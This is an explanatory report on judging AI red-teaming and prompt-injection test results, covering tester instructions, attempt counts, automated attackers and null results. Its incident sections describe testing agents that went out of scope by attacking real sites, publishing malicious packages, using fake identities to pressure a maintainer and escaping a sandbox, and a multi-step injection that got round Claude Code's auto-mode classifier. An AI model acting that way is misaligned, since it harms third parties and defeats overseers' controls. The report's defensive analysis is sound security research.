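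Funding from sources other than the client helps an assessor stay independent. Donations fund METR, an organisation that assesses AI developers, though those developers have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure use. A close relationship with the client can worry outsiders as much as payment does. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that giving METR's researchers this access to Anthropic's internal systems raised questions about independence. The same access very likely gives METR better evidence.

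Developers want some control over publication because a report may contain trade secrets or a working attack on a flaw that is still open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was not a security test, but a contract for one could include the same terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

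Anthropic had even more power over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR described the terms and what Anthropic did with them. Without those statements, readers might have thought both documents were equally complete.

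Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. A security report sometimes gives readers a working attack, which is seldom true of the evidence Cotra discusses, about the risk that people lose control of AI. Testers can deal with this danger by delaying publication until the developer has fixed the flaw. Setting a final date after which they may publish anyway prevents the developer from blocking publication.

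### An experiment on the wording of instructions

Even when the rules permit an attack, testers may not think of it if their instructions direct their attention elsewhere. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much the instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the conditions of testing, including forbidden actions, the testers' expertise, scoring, time limits and incentives. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives ranged from prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

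For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human red teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. They used a language model to rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

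An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with an established automatic method. Feffer and colleagues ran all of them against five models with openly available weights, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a success. The researchers removed responses that had failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812.

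| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, at a middle level, or precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without or with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without or with a definition of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The effect of more precise instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more precise. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest wording, 16.0% with the middle version and 22.7% with the narrowest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that precision helps when it focuses the attacker's search, and hurts when it directs the attacker to something the target is well defended against or leaves too little room to explore. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded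 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm broadly, and about 5% of the time with either of the more precise versions.

They also compared the influence of the instructions with that of the model under attack. A typical difference between risk domains multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplied them by about 1.31. If attacks succeed 17% of the time, the first would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The choice of harm to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model to attack, though neither had a very large effect. The measured properties of the instructions explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the risk domain, the original template and the target model brought this to about 10%.

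There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to a test of an email assistant. The testers were simulated, and people may respond to instructions differently. The harms were things a chatbot might write for a malicious user, so no attack had to hijack an agent or make it use a tool. One model wrote most of the attacks, although the main patterns also appeared when a stronger commercial model wrote them and when that model was the target. The evidence on length, examples and definitions is also partly observational. The researchers assigned the risk and the level of detail, but not whether the original templates had examples, so the seven-point gain from examples may come partly from other differences in the templates that had them.

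Lack of permission also limited the experiment. Feffer and colleagues asked several other companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and did not attack those models.

They conclude that a success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That goes too far for a claim that an attack is possible, because one success proves it whatever the instructions were. The conclusion is much stronger for comparisons of rates, because a difference of a few percentage points between two products could come from the instructions alone. It also holds for claims that a harm is absent. If testers were asked only to steal data, their results are poor evidence about whether the agent can be made to delete mail, even if the rules allowed them to try that all week.

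In the example engagement, the client could give one tester a broad brief and the other a precise one, then have them swap briefs halfway through. The experiment doesn't prove that the testers would find more this way, but rewriting a page of instructions takes little work.

### When AI agents do the testing

Testers now hand some of the work to AI agents, as CAISI did when it used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Written rules matter more in these tests, because human testers also follow many unwritten ones. A penetration tester's contract doesn't need to forbid inventing several people and using them to pressure a stranger. Feffer and colleagues found that human red teamers are frequently instructed what not to do, whereas agents are often told that they have no ethical constraints.

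In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the scope of security exercises and acted against real systems. The exercises tested the agents' own hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards off. But the agents were still doing an attacker's work under someone else's rules, so the same failures could occur in any engagement that uses agents.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting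 real-world harm.

Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so 9 in 43 is an unreliable estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere.

The agents had some rules. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. One prompt quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also told agents to use a virtual environment if they needed to install new packages. But UK AISI had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet, or told them to avoid social engineering. Scientific American points out that an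 agent with a broad enough goal and real-world access can find and exploit ambiguities in the rules.

Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, which sometimes occurred even when agents had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Another group of incidents happened in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model did have access. In one exercise, the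 fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked that website. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.

Anthropic initially found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, but its search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reports that a much wider search found no others as severe. A client that relies on logs to show that its testing agents stayed in scope has to know which logs were reviewed.

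Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the instructions for the exercise whose target shared a name with a real domain included the target's internal addresses, and that nobody told the models to attack the real domain. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where the model could look. Both accounts can be true, because instructions can tell models where the target is without restricting them to it.

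In July, Anthropic thought its model probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure in the model's own aims and conduct. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' part in the incidents. It described motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better instructions would remove some of the confusion, but a client can't count on them to restrain a model that explains away such evidence.

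A newer model does not necessarily need fewer rules. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the most recent model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

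The Irregular case also bears on independence. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that its environments were involved in incidents all three disclosed. One tester's mistake therefore affected several developers' tests. Irregular published its own account after its clients' public statements, out of respect for their processes. This was ordinary courtesy to customers, and it meant that outsiders heard the clients' versions first.

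### Limits built into the environment

Instructions may fail to restrain a testing agent because models don't reliably obey them, which is part of the reason for the engagement. The testing agent also reads untrusted content, which could contain text that hijacks it. Limits enforced by the network don't depend on the model's obedience, but somebody has to check them, and they can have flaws. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

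After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices. By default, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that can connect only to the model. Before the test, the organisation has the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved. Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. A monitor that has been given the scope ends the run and alerts a person if the agent breaks the rules.

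Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

These restrictions make the test less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. A sealed environment would rule out any attack on the email assistant that needs a web page the attacker controls or a real address to receive stolen mail. The client can restore some of that realism by running its own website and mail server inside the sealed environment, though these have the usual drawbacks of mock services.

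Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate attacks as problematic. An automatic monitor that stops every flagged run could therefore cut off the attacks the client is paying for, and the report would show fewer successes. A looser monitor could miss real incidents. Those that Irregular describes occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and its tests typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs by hand.

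UK AISI is building finer network controls for its cyber ranges, which should let agents do what the task needs without giving them access to the whole internet. It has also used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, working on a staging copy whose defences exactly mirror those of the live system. Every model found weaknesses worth patching, and one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. An organisation can build such an exact copy when it owns the whole system. An email assistant that depends on a rented model and other companies' services is harder to copy, so its client will more often have to choose between a safe test and a realistic one.

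### Rules a reader needs to see

To interpret the findings, a reader needs at least the following:

- the instructions the testers received, in full or, if publishing them would help attackers, described by risk, level of detail, length, examples and definitions
- the actions and kinds of attack the client ruled out, and any attacks the testers wanted to try but couldn't
- the accounts and data the testers used, and whether they could use credentials they found
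- the definition of success, the severity scale, and the number of findings the client rejected or downgraded
- the stop conditions, and each occasion on which they cut an attack short
- who chose and paid the testers, what other business they have with the client, and whether their pay depended on what they found
- who could edit, delay or block the report, and whether they did
- for AI testers, what the prompt told them about their limits, what the network actually allowed, and who checked that the two agreed

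## How much testing time and how many attempts a result represents

Two teams can test the same assistant under the same rules but put in very different amounts of effort. One may try each attack once, while the other spends a week reworking a single email until it works. To judge the results, readers need to know how many hours went into each part of the product, how often the testers repeated each attack, and whether they adapted their attacks to the assistant's behavior.

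### Ninety-six hours

The testers in the example engagement have 20 tester-days. They spend four on set-up, which involves getting the accounts to work, filling the test mailboxes, reading the architecture documents and checking that the logs record what the assistant does. They spend another four writing the report. That leaves 12 days, or 96 hours, for attacks. If the client drops all its exclusions and the testers divide this time evenly among the 30 combinations of entry channel and harmful outcome, each combination gets 3.2 hours.

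If a tester needs ten minutes per attempt to revise the hostile email, reset the mailbox, ask the assistant for a summary and read the log, 3.2 hours per combination allows 19 attempts. That is enough to try about five ideas four times each. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That was a different kind of attack, but testers with 3.2 hours would have moved on to the next combination about halfway through.

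If the client keeps its exclusions, the eight remaining combinations each get 12 hours, or 72 attempts. Which plan finds more flaws depends largely on how long each combination takes to prepare. Suppose every combination has one flaw, which testers take ten hours on average to find, with the same chance of finding it in each hour of searching. Their chance of finding it within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−t/10). The table gives the expected number of flaws found.

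| Preparation needed per combination | 30 combinations, 3.2 hours each | 8 combinations, 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| One hour | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Two hours | 3.4 | 5.1 |

With no preparation, the broad plan finds more, because the testers spend less time searching for flaws they have already found. With two hours of preparation per combination, preparation takes up 60 of the broad plan's 96 hours, leaving 36 for attacks. Even in the top row, the broad plan misses the flaw in any given combination 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the narrow plan. A client that wants a list of things to fix may prefer the broad plan, but finding no flaw in a given combination is then much weaker evidence that none exists.

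The testers could also combine the two plans by spending an hour on each of the 30 combinations and the other 66 hours on the four that look most promising or most harmful, or an extra 16.5 hours each. Their report would need to list the hours for each combination, because "30 combinations in 96 hours" describes both this plan and the even split.

### Different searches find different flaws

The same number of hours can also produce different findings, depending on who searches and how. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compared two search methods on nine versions of one small web application, each built by a different professional team in 30 hours. Finifter read the source code of every version, which took just under three hours per version on average, close to the 3.2 hours in the example engagement. An automated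 tool attacked the running applications.

The two methods found 91 flaws in total. Reading the code found 71 and the tool found 39, but only 19 flaws were found by both. In one version, the reader found one flaw and the tool found seven others. In another, the reader found 12 and the tool found only one of those.

The reader missed 20 flaws that the tool found. Eight resembled flaws he had found in the same version, so he evidently had the skill to spot them but overlooked them. Another eight were in code from outside frameworks, which he had not examined. Because only one person read the code, the experiment compares methods rather than people.

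Results also vary by reviewer. Thirty developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

Testers of an email assistant lack the checklists that exist for conventional code, so their results could easily vary more. In the example engagement, the two testers could work separately for the first few days and then compare findings. They would duplicate some work, but the client would learn how much each had missed that the other found. It can't learn this if the testers split the combinations between them from the start.

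### An attack developed for the target

Testers need time to adapt their attacks, and an early experiment shows how much that time can matter. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests, published in January 2025, of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent comes across an injected instruction during an ordinary task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out.

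The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They measured the results on tasks they had held back, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red teamers had not used to develop them.

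Both measurements tested the same agent. A client whose testers ran only the known attacks would have seen a success rate of 11%, and might have been reassured because this version of the model resisted those attacks much better than the previous one. CAISI doesn't say how many hours the red teaming took, so the experiment can't show how much testing time a client would have to pay for to get from 11% to 81%. It does show that the success rate for known attacks can be far below what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

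### The arithmetic of trying again

An attacker can also repeat an attack. CAISI measured this on five of the attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

A short calculation helps interpret the 80%. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case, the attacker succeeds at least once:

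chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 72% in 25 and over 99% in 100 attempts.

The attack in CAISI's experiment probably worked nearly always in some cases and rarely or never in others. If it had had the same 57% chance of success in every case, the chance of it failing 25 times in a row would have been 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, but it failed all 25 times in about a fifth of cases. The table compares three possibilities, of which the last two fit both of CAISI's averages.

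| Assumed chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% in every case | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 71% in four-fifths of cases, zero in the rest | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% in 56% of cases, 3% in the rest | 57% | 79% | 98% |

A client would face very different risks in the last two rows. In one, a fifth of the cases are safe from these attacks however often the attacker tries, while in the other a patient attacker eventually succeeds in nearly every case. A reader can't tell the two apart from CAISI's two averages, but could from results for each scenario at several numbers of attempts. CAISI did break its results down by task and found large differences. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. It stole large amounts of data much less often, though CAISI warns against ignoring that risk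 because the harm would be great.

When success rates vary between cases but the attempts within each case are independent, putting the average rate into the formula always overestimates the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds at least once, because many of the extra successes come in cases where the attacker has already succeeded. When the attacker learns from each failure, the formula can underestimate that share. A 100-attempt figure calculated from a one-attempt figure can therefore be too high or too low.

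The number of attempts that matters also depends on the product. Someone attacking one executive's mailbox may get only a few tries before the executive notices. Someone who sends the same email to 1,000 users gets 1,000 tries with very little effort. If each try had a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of compromising at least one user.

### Attempt curves for recent models

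Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 does so for several settings. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. In computer use, the model operates a computer through its screen as a person would. Anthropic ran the browser test with its own adaptive attacker. The figures below are all for the model with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting.

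| Surface | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, without added safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% after 200 |
| Computer use, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Computer use, with added safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% after 200 |
| Browser, without added safeguards | 0.29% | 2.06% after 10 |

After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against the same model ranges from 0% to almost 79% depending on the surface, so a result on one surface is a poor guide to another. Every 200-attempt figure for computer use is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the attacker had only 14 goals. If so, it reached 11 without the added safeguards and eight with them. The safeguards clearly made single attempts less successful, but a difference of three goals is weak evidence of how well they work against a persistent attacker.

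The quality of the attacker mattered even more than the number of attempts. An earlier version of Shade had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts against both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with extended thinking. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, which had a 78.6% success rate against both models. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test scenarios were simple and the model always came across the injected text. Even so, a customer who had seen only the older result would have taken it as very strong evidence of safety.

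The browser results give another check on the formula. For Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded. If that chance had been the same in every scenario, ten attempts at each would have broken 48% of them. The attacker broke 18.77%, or 73 of 389. Roughly one attempt in three worked in those 73 scenarios, and none worked in the other 316. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the average, because the developer can examine what the 73 scenarios have in common.

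An older result for Opus 4.5 shows the curve flattening as attempts increase. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula's prediction is fairly close for ten attempts, at 38%, but much too high for 100, at 99%. Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected errors in how the benchmark graded attacks, so these figures are useful only for the shape of the curve.

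On the corrected benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% of the time without it. In computer use, extended thinking made the model more resistant. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the gap amounts to little more than one scenario. Anthropic did not see attacks succeed more often with extended thinking in its other tests, and it had no access to the transcripts that might have explained the result.

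Attack success rates had fallen considerably by July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This looks like real progress, but the 0% result still depends on the attacker used, as the two versions of Shade showed.

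A model that leads on one test may not lead on the others. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, although its coding and computer-use scores fell between those of two earlier models. Anthropic has since tested and released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, so a company choosing a model now needs figures for the exact version it would use. It may not find comparable results across different numbers of attempts for every developer. VentureBeat listed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 results at several numbers of attempts but only a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

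### What automated attackers add

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, which limits how quickly a developer can find new kinds of failure. OpenAI's automated alternative, also called GPT-Red, is a model trained to find prompt injections.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model of the same name. The model receives a goal, such as stealing private data, and a place where it may put text, such as the body of an email. It writes an attack, sends it to the target model, and revises it based on the response, repeating this until it settles on an attack or runs out of time. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve against one another. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and the defenders earned one for resisting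 and finishing their original task. This training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent production models.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of this gap comes from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too.

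Wallace and colleagues also compared refining an attack with starting afresh each time. They gave the same attacking model the same number of tries against a target, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each response. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. The same number of attempts can therefore put quite different amounts of pressure on an agent, so a report should state whether the attacker saw the results of earlier attempts.

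The number of attempts on the live product can also understate the effort behind an attack. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation before it attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The live agent's logs would contain only the finished attack, not the practice.

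Automation can also shorten the set-up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent that chooses, runs and reports attacks after a tester describes the goal in ordinary language. The researchers, who work for Dreadnode, the company behind the tool, say it reduces weeks of work to hours. Their main example is an attack on a chatbot model rather than an email assistant. Even if a similar tool cut the example engagement's set-up from four tester-days to one, the gain would be useful but modest, with 120 hours for attacks instead of 96, or four hours per combination instead of 3.2.

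The number of attempts changes far more. Ten copies of an automated attacker running day and night, at two minutes per attempt, would make 7,200 attempts a day, or 240 for each of the 30 combinations. The human testers made 19 per combination in the whole engagement. At an assumed 20 cents of model use per attempt, the day's run would cost $1,440.

Testers still have to verify the successes that the software flags. If it flags 2% of those attempts and each takes ten minutes to verify, one day's run produces 24 hours of checking, or three tester-days. Checking four such runs would take all the time set aside for attacks. The testers can group similar successes and check a sample from each group, but their report should then give both the number flagged and the number verified.

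The strongest automated attackers may also be unavailable to outside testers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that real attackers cannot get it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company was already using automated attackers on its browser agent by December 2025. A firm hired for ten days to test such a product could spend most of that time repeating the developer's search with weaker tools. It would do better to ask which attacks the developer's software has covered and start with those it has not.

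### More attempts without more kinds of attack

A test can include a very large number of attempts but only a few kinds of attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attempts to make two Anthropic models produce harmful content, covering 7,826 harmful requests. All the attempts came from four families of automated attack, so the results can show in some detail how the models respond to those families, but not how they would respond to other kinds of attack.

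Automated attackers tend to narrow their search because they are rewarded for success, and repeating what works is the easiest way to keep succeeding. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI got more variety by training against many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks developed for one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each target.

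The test's set-up also limits which attacks it can find. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker could change only one tool response or a small set of files, usually at a place chosen in advance. Under that set-up, no number of extra attempts would produce an attack on the email assistant that spreads an instruction across an email and a calendar invitation. GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images or take several turns of conversation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

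GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was under 4% on the competition scenarios, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red wrote, so the result partly shows that the model had learned to resist this particular attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time in tests on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the training, although some grading errors and ambiguous cases lowered those figures. It resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition's dataset, but the people who wrote them had been attacking older models.

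In the example engagement, the client could let software produce variations on known attacks while the two testers look for new kinds. The testers might try an instruction split across two messages, or a file name that the assistant reads as a command. Their report should then count attempts separately for each kind of attack. If 7,000 of 7,200 attempts were rewordings of one fake message from an administrator, the assistant was tested thoroughly against that message but only 200 times against anything else.

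## What can be concluded when testers find nothing

Suppose the two testers finish their ten days and none of their attacks on the email assistant has worked. The client would like to tell its customers something based on this result. To conclude anything about untried attacks, the client needs a reason to think the testers tried a wide enough range.

People who cite a test as evidence that an agent is safe usually give one of five reasons: a large number of attempts failed, the testers completed a checklist of attack types, they tried every path data can take through the product, new findings became rare as the test went on, or the product's design prevents the harm even if an attacker fools the model. These reasons differ greatly in strength. We start with a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, because it had a very large number of failed attempts and an outsider challenged it within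 weeks.

### 720 attempts without a success

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on its user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve many of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews them instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the safety evidence for that decision.

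Part of the evidence came from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

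Attacks may fail because they were ineffective or because the test set-up was broken. There is some evidence against both explanations here, because the same scenarios succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against a rival coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with a comparable automatic reviewer. With that reviewer off, they succeeded 19.03% of the time. Any client that receives a null result should ask whether the same attacks have worked on another system.

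The test has two weaknesses, and Anthropic discloses the facts behind both. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so nobody had adapted them to the models in the results. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the zero is evidence about the models but very little evidence about the classifier. Other tests were harder for the classifier. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with paid participants. Even after Anthropic had strengthened it, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted in coding sessions.

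### The upper bound on a rate of zero

Zero successes in 720 attempts do not show that the success rate is zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true success rate were higher than the bound, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by *n*, the number of attempts, gives nearly the same bound. For 720 attempts, it is about 0.4%.

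But ten runs of one scenario are not fully independent tests, because they use the same hostile text in the same place, and a text that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, each scenario works either every time or never, so nine of its ten runs add nothing, *n* is 72, and the bound is 4.1%. The data can't show which figure is nearer the truth, because testers can only measure how much the outcome varies between runs if some runs succeed.

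The scenarios may also resemble one another. Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct ideas the 72 scenarios were based on, so the last row of this table uses an invented number.

| What counts as an independent draw | Number of draws | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Every scenario | 72 | 4.1% |
| Every underlying idea, if there were eight | 8 | 31% |

All three bounds also assume that the next attack is drawn from the same source, and in the same way, as the test attacks. Real attackers look for a scenario that works and reuse it, rather than picking one at random. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the hostile web pages a tester might write would hijack the agent every time. A random sample of 720 pages would contain none of them 93% of the time, and the 0.4% bound would be correct for the average page. But an attacker who found one of these rare pages would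 succeed on every attempt. So neither the 0.4% bound nor the 4.1% bound limits an adaptive attacker's success rate.

The argument from many failed attempts is strongest when the attacks are a random sample. A mail provider could randomly select 720 hostile emails from those its users already receive and test a new assistant on them. If none hijacked the assistant, the provider could put an upper limit on how often current hostile email would do so. That limit might not hold once senders learned that the assistant existed.

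### An attack built for the target

On 26 August 2026, twelve days after the change of default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi) published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He wanted to see how the reported rate of 0.00% would hold up against an attack designed for this target.

In Rehberger's test, the user asked only for a summary of a web page. The page made the agent's page-reading tool fail, so the agent turned to the command line and downloaded some files. It refused to run a program that came with them and wrote its own program to read them instead. That program loaded code that Rehberger had placed among the files, and his code then ran on the user's computer. Each step looked reasonable by itself. veganmosfet (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that the classifier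 receives the agent's tool calls but not their results. This keeps hostile text away from the classifier, but presumably also makes it harder for the classifier to notice when something the agent has just downloaded makes an ordinary command dangerous.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger ran three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes. With only five runs per variant, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

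| | Trajectory Labs' test | Rehberger's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Models, all in Claude Code's auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
| How the agent reached web content | Browser tools built by Trajectory Labs | Claude Code's own page-reading tool, then the command line |
| What the attacks were made for | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 in auto mode |
| What counted as success | An action that would cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
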